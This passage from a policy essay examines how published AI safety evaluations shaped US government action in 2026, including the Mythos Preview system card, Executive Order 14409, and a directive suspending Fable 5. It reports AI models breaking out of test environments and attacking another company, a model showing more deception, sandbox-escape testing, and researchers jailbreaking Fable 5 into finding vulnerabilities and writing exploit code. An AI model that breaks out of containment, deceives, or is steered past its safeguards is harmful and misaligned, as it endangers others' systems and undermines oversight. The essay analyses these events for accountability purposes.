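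Jacobs justified the bill by pointing to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Beyer mentioned recent incidents and experts' warnings, but neither cited a system card. The sponsors were still collecting comments on the text in late November, and the bill will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has also asked for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and expects an opportunity early in 2027.

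### Sanctions and their causes

None of these actions has yet led to a sanction against a developer. The subpoena forced OpenAI to respond and no doubt cost it legal fees, but it was part of an inquiry, not a penalty. The lawsuit would lead to a sanction if a judge issued an order or a penalty, or if OpenAI accepted binding terms in a settlement. The accord relies on companies to comply voluntarily, and the federal bills have not become law.

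Published evaluations played very different roles in the two California cases. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would not exist without OpenAI's system card and framework, and it led to no announced investigation. In the Hugging Face case, Bonta could have sued without any system card, using the attack and OpenAI's general assurances about security. He would have been much less likely to sue without the attack. OpenAI's safety reports strengthened his case. The lawsuit is therefore attributed evidence that an official read and used published findings, but it does not show that the findings made him act.

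## How published tests affect decisions without public pressure

The American government's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of officials acting on safety tests without public pressure. Anthropic made the model's hacking ability public in April 2026, and within ten weeks officials had warned the largest banks, issued an executive order and forced two later Anthropic models offline. No public campaign about the tests preceded these actions, and officials seem to have received most of their information privately.

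### The Mythos Preview findings

Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not release the model to the public. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. One bug had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026).

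The card gives figures for more controlled tests. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% on a single try, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, the models had to turn crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview exploited four of the bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and not reliably. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences for this test, so success did not amount to an attack that would work on a real Firefox user.

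Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks by itself. It failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Its safety framework did not require these restrictions, according to a footnote in the card. So if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, a watchdog comparing the card with the framework, as the Midas Project did for OpenAI, would have found no broken promise.

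### The meeting with the banks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several large banks on the day the card came out. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they arranged the meeting at short notice to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems.

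The officials can hardly have called the meeting because they had read the system card, which was more than 200 pages long and came out the same day. Anthropic said that it had discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials before the release, and the card says that government organisations tested the model in advance. Nobody has published what was said in those discussions, so outsiders can't tell how much officials learned from them beyond what is in the card. The meeting is good evidence that the model's abilities worried officials, but not good evidence that the published evaluation caused that worry.

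Publication may have mattered more outside the United States. The Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with Canada's major banks three days later, and a newspaper reported that the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. Anthropic or the American government may have briefed the two central banks too, but by then they could also read the published findings.

Bessent and Powell were warning organisations that a similar model might attack them, not holding Anthropic to account. Such a warning is a valuable use of a test result, but Peixoto's chain does not include it.

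### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

By May the Trump administration, which had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on its first day, was considering whether the government should test new models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that future models might have to be proven safe "just like an FDA drug" and that an order would probably apply to Mythos first, as MeriTalk reported. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them.

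Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos alone. Its columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, but most other accounts also give the model a large role. The work may have begun earlier, according to one anonymous source in Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. The source said a plan for the Pentagon to test AI systems used by federal, state and local governments was under way before Mythos was released. Mythos probably sped up that plan and widened the debate to include models for everyone else.

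President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic published the card. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides.
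3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose partners who will get the model early, to help protect critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order says it does not authorise a licensing requirement. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

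The order mentions neither Mythos nor any system card, but Anthropic describes having a private role in it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, the company says it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the order. It lists the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and national security agencies. Ten weeks earlier was late April, about two weeks after the card came out. Officials who could question Anthropic's staff directly had little need for the card, although it may have helped them decide what to ask.

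### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released its next model in two versions on 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and selected partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Three days later, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

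The letter gave no details of the government's security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the directive followed concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. Hellard's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon reportedly went to Anthropic first, and that Jassy was worried about frontier models in general.

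Anthropic complied with the directive but thought it was a mistake. It repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce it. If this result is right, the government had taken away an ability that anyone could get elsewhere. Officials may have had further reasons that they did not share, but outsiders cannot judge whether the response was proportionate without knowing them.

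The two sides settled the matter in private. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both versions four days later. Anthropic says that government researchers at CAISI tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but Anthropic is the only public source for that verdict.

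In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help with the testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result an "uneasy truce". Bove also cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

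The directive was a sanction, because it was a binding order that kept a product with hundreds of millions of users off the market for more than two weeks. It was probably far more expensive than a fine under SB 53. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that it was the first known case of the government ordering a leading AI company to shut off a model as unsafe for the public. Yet nobody outside the companies and the government had objected to anything. Most people learned of the problem when Anthropic announced that the models were no longer available.

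Anthropic's published evaluations do not seem to have prompted the directive either. The company had said at launch that its safeguards could probably never stop every jailbreak, but officials acted on a specific demonstration from a company they had reason to trust.

### Tests that the public cannot see

Officials finished the voluntary framework for Executive Order 14409 by its August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, and that the framework itself is unclassified but still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

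Keeping some of this secret makes sense, because a hostile government that knew the tests could work out which attacks American officials can detect. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the process works. They would see an unexplained delay if the NSA found a serious danger and the developer postponed a release, and an ordinary product launch if the NSA missed the danger.

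Congress may not learn much more. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for legislators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and their staff can already handle classified work.

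The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how little outsiders can learn. OpenAI showed officials what the model could do and, at their request, released it only to a small group of partners on 26 June. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that after the directive against Anthropic, developers can no longer treat such requests as voluntary. The administration still says it prefers cooperation to regulation, as the vice president did at the September launch of the White House accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

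The government has also cut back its own publications. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, though the centre was expected to keep testing internally. But NIST has since listed assessments of several Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute.

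Two members of Congress have used those publications in letters to the executive branch. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish, citing its evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and arguing that they help businesses avoid unsafe models (Budd 2026). In August, Democratic representative Ro Khanna quoted the joint study's finding that the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and asked the Commerce Secretary how he would respond (Khanna 2026). Because both letters cite the tests, they are evidence that published tests reach officials without any public outcry. Private briefings would not have had the same effect, because the company or the White House chooses which officials receive them.

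### Effects that the chain leaves out

Peixoto's chain leaves out some effects of publication. Developers may take more care because they expect exposure, experts can correct errors in what a developer publishes, and rivals can copy good practices they read about. If these effects are large, publication could be worthwhile even if the public never reacts.

Restaurants that had to post their hygiene grades seem to have improved their hygiene because they expected the grades to be public, but there is much less evidence of a similar effect in AI. Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review of a model before most of its staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview, and it later reported on the review in the model's card. The company says it held the review because the model might damage its internal systems. It does not mention wanting to look careful in public, though few companies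 would admit to that. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it also no longer had to publish a card showing more deception than the previous model, but the safety reasons it gave are enough to explain the decision.

A better test would compare the models a developer has to write about with those it keeps private. If the prospect of publication matters, developers should be less careful with the private models. The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern, since it came from unreleased models that, according to California's attorney general, lacked the usual protections. But developers also have a technical reason to remove protections when they measure hacking ability, so this case alone cannot show whether the prospect of publication matters.

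It is easier to show that published errors get corrected. When Anthropic corrected the Eleos findings in the Mythos Preview card, it also renamed one of its own measures, which readers could have confused with a public leaderboard. The list of changes doesn't show whether outside experts noticed these problems, and the corrections were minor. Amazon's researchers had a much larger effect, but they found the weakness by using Fable 5, which they could have done even if Anthropic had never published a card.

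Rival companies copy one another, though often under government pressure. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, much as Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, but it did so because officials asked. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier. The most voluntary example may be how quickly Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts after OpenAI announced the one at Hugging Face.

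After the June directive, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's technique shows why developers need such a scale and why agreeing on one will be hard. By Anthropic's account, the technique would score very low on the first point because weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on the third because it mostly involved asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's outline doesn't include a method for combining the scores, so two companies could still disagree about whether a jailbreak like this is serious.

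### When publication does harm

Publication could also make matters worse, most obviously by penalising the most open developers. Some commentators thought this had happened to Anthropic. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the June directive on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, called the directive a significant escalation by the government but agreed that Anthropic had invited tighter controls.

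Events in Washington give this view some support. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 companies to 120. According to Axios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities by then and was generally available. But the government also restricted OpenAI's next model, and the June directive followed Amazon's report rather than anything Anthropic had published. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also makes it hard to tell whether candour was the cause.

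A card that reports extraordinary hacking ability is partly an advertisement, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion the month after it announced Mythos Preview. Reporting careless testing or frequent deception has no such benefit. A developer that wanted to look honest with little harm to its business would therefore publish many alarming results about what its models can do and fewer about its own mistakes.

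A duty to publish could also discourage testing. Suppose that a test costs t and has a probability q of finding a fault. Finding the fault saves the developer s, perhaps by preventing an accident, but publishing it costs c in lost business or legal trouble. The developer gains from running the test only if

q × (s − c) > t

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost the developer $10 million (all figures are invented). If the result stays private, the expected saving is $2 million and the test is worth running. If publishing the fault would cost $6 million, the expected saving falls to $0.8 million, which is less than the cost of the test, so the developer does better not to run it. This calculation omits the value of publishing a good result, which would make testing more worthwhile.

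Documented cases of a developer avoiding a test for this reason are hard to find, and would be even if it happened often. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it may stop reporting one family of hacking tests because its models now solve nearly all of them. That is a sound reason, but a reader could not easily tell it from an excuse. Outside testers make avoidance harder because they may find the fault even if the developer doesn't test for it.

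Critics also worry that testing reassures people without making them safer. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations reverse the burden of proof, because developers may go ahead unless somebody shows that a model is dangerous, when they should have to show that it is safe. The essay adds that evaluators depend on developers for access, and that people take evaluators' silence about the largest risks as a sign that all is well.

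One reader replied that the burden of proof already lay with the public, because companies may do whatever the law does not forbid. Another reader thought that experienced evaluators make it easier to pass strict laws, since legislators can require an existing practice instead of inventing one. According to the essay, no model was ever blocked, postponed or constrained before release because of outside evaluations. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 may be an exception, though it is unclear whether officials tested the model or only heard OpenAI's description of it.

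The worry about reassurance is harder to dismiss. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but also says that it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may endanger clients more than a careless novice does by taking them up harder climbs. A reader who sees only the first statement will be much too confident. However, the officials who read or heard about Mythos were alarmed rather than reassured.

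### Whom the officials answer to

Influence of this kind can protect the public, but whether it makes developers accountable depends on whom they are supposed to answer to. If they answer to the government, the June directive counts as accountability. Officials learned of a possible fault, imposed serious consequences, and got better safeguards and earlier access to new models in return.

Even on that view, the case does not meet Lindstedt and Naurin's requirement of a penalty for misconduct, because nobody has shown that Anthropic did anything wrong. The company had disclosed that jailbreaks were likely, and the directive included no explanation of what it should have done differently. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

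If the public is the principal, as in Peixoto's account, citizens need to know roughly what officials are doing to judge them. If a test result is secret, voters can't punish an administration for ignoring a danger it revealed, or for inventing a danger to hurt a company the administration dislikes. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the present secrecy would make it hard to detect.

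The government could be more accountable without revealing how its tests work. It could publish how many models it examined, which releases it asked developers to limit, and, once the danger had passed, its reasons for each request. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model. Under these rules, officials could still act within hours on a private warning, and the public could later judge whether they were right.
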